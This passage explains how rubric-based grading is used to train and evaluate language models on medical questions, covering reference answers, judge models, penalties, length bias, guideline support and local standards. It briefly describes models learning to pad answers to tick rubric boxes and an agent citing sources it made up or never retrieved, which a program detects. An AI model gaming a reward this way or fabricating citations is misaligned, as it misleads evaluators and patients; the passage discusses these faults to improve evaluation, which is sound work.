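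When a reference answer is more detailed, the rubric draws its criteria from that answer. Another question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood over the first four hours. The reference calculates a full correction of 780 units but recommends giving about 150 for safety, so the rubric makes "about 150" an essential criterion. If the reference were wrong, the rubric would penalize correct answers, as the faulty answer keys did for finance and mathematics questions.

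HealthBench favors rubric-trained models in this comparison because it also scores answers with rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues also trained models on science questions and tested them on multiple-choice questions from GPQA, which are scored without rubrics. Training with rubrics again beat training with the judge's rating alone, by up to 7% in relative terms, but it had only a small advantage over training with a judge that was given the reference answer.

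Rubrics also helped judges, especially small ones, choose between a good medical answer and a deliberately damaged copy, and rubrics based on reference answers helped most. The larger gain for small judges matches the finding of Shi and colleagues that weaker judges gain most from a reference. Testing with damaged copies may overstate the benefit on real answers, whose faults are less clear-cut than planted ones.

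A rubric can also supplement an answer key. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes experiments in which training with answer checks for closed questions and rubrics for open ones worked better than training with either reward alone. In mathematics, a rubric can penalize faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer.

### Faults that nobody listed

A rubric doesn't account for strengths or faults that its writers didn't foresee. For this reason, Mazeika and colleagues abandoned rubrics when evaluating freelance projects. Medical rubrics can have the same gaps. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* compares people and models as evaluators of health advice in Rwanda. It attributes the difference in their performance mainly to the people's clinical knowledge of the local context, which was missing from the rubric.

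One remedy is to have the judge use the whole rubric as a guide and give a single rating. Gunjal and colleagues compared this method with a weighted sum of separate decisions, and the single rating worked better overall. The judge can mark down a dangerous mistake that no criterion covers, if it notices the mistake. However, nobody can see exactly which criteria determined the rating.

Rubric writers can also add penalties for mistakes they expect. In the training experiments, removing the penalties from model-written rubrics made no difference (37.2% with and without them). Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are poor at predicting which mistakes matter, though experts may be better at it. Gumus cites two industry benchmarks with expert-written rubrics, one on pathology reports and one on clinical trial documents. In both, penalties for unsupported additions account for most of the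 difference between the leading models.

### Answers that tick every box

A model trained or selected on rubric scores may learn to mention everything a physician might have listed. If the rubric has no penalty for padding, a long, unfocused answer can outscore a short one that a patient would understand. One response is to adjust scores for length. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes another, which weights each criterion by its clinical importance and the harm an error could do, regardless of how long an answer needs to be to meet it.

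When points are added up, many small merits can also make up for a serious omission, unless the omission has its own penalty, as in the hemophilia rubric. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of 2,500 Chinese clinical cases, instead requires an answer to cover a minimum number of a case's 30 criteria. Gumus keeps the sum but uses large penalties. An answer loses 6 points for citing a source that the agent made up or never retrieved, more than the 5 points it earns for correctly reporting both the direction and the size of a treatment's effect. A program checks for this by comparing the citations with the agent's search record, so a persuasive answer can't avoid the penalty by swaying the judge.

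Grading an empty answer is an easy way to find some badly worded criteria before anyone uses them. Gumus sent the judge an empty answer with each rubric, expecting the answer to meet no criteria. For 14 of the first 30 questions, the judge marked the empty answer as meeting the penalty criterion for refusing to help, because it counted giving no answer as a refusal. Gumus then reworded the criterion to require an explicit refusal.

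### Whose criteria, and at what cost

Few organizations can recruit 262 physicians. Gunjal and colleagues' results suggest that a model can write useful rubrics from reference answers. This should take experts less time than writing and weighting every criterion, though someone still has to supply or check the answers. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "contains correct information", would take even less work, but it did worse in their tests because it left out what each question required.

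Even a large group of physicians may base a criterion only on their own opinions. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench for giving no evidence for its criteria and no rationale for their weights, so different questions may follow different standards. *GAPS* instead generates rubrics automatically from medical guidelines. In the evidence-traceable benchmark, physicians still write the criteria, but every medical claim is linked to a source and two independent reviewers settle disputed criteria.

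A later check suggests that physicians' criteria mostly agree with guidelines. *Position* (2026), a paper on how medical AI research treats patient outcomes, examined the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional. Of the 985 that concerned clinical matters, guidelines supported 881 and contradicted 28. For the rest, guidelines didn't address the matter or the evidence was unsettled. A language model made these classifications, and the researchers checked by hand and put its error rate at 3% at most. A model that follows the guidelines may lose points on the 28 contradicted criteria.

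Guidelines can show that a criterion is correct, but usually not whether it deserves 10 points or 5. This may not matter much for training. In experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, removing the labels that ranked criteria by importance did not lower the score (38.8% without them, 37.2% with them), whereas keeping only the essential criteria reduced it to 34.9%. But when judging a single reply, the weights can determine the result, as in the hemophilia case.

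Standards also differ between places. A clinic may not have the drug or scanner that a criterion requires, and its patients may have different diseases. ClinConsensus therefore uses criteria based on Chinese practice, and *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* uses cases written in Kenya. HealthBench covers many countries, but its average score could hide poor advice for any one country. A hospital choosing a model would learn more from a smaller rubric that its own clinicians had checked against the treatments they can provide.
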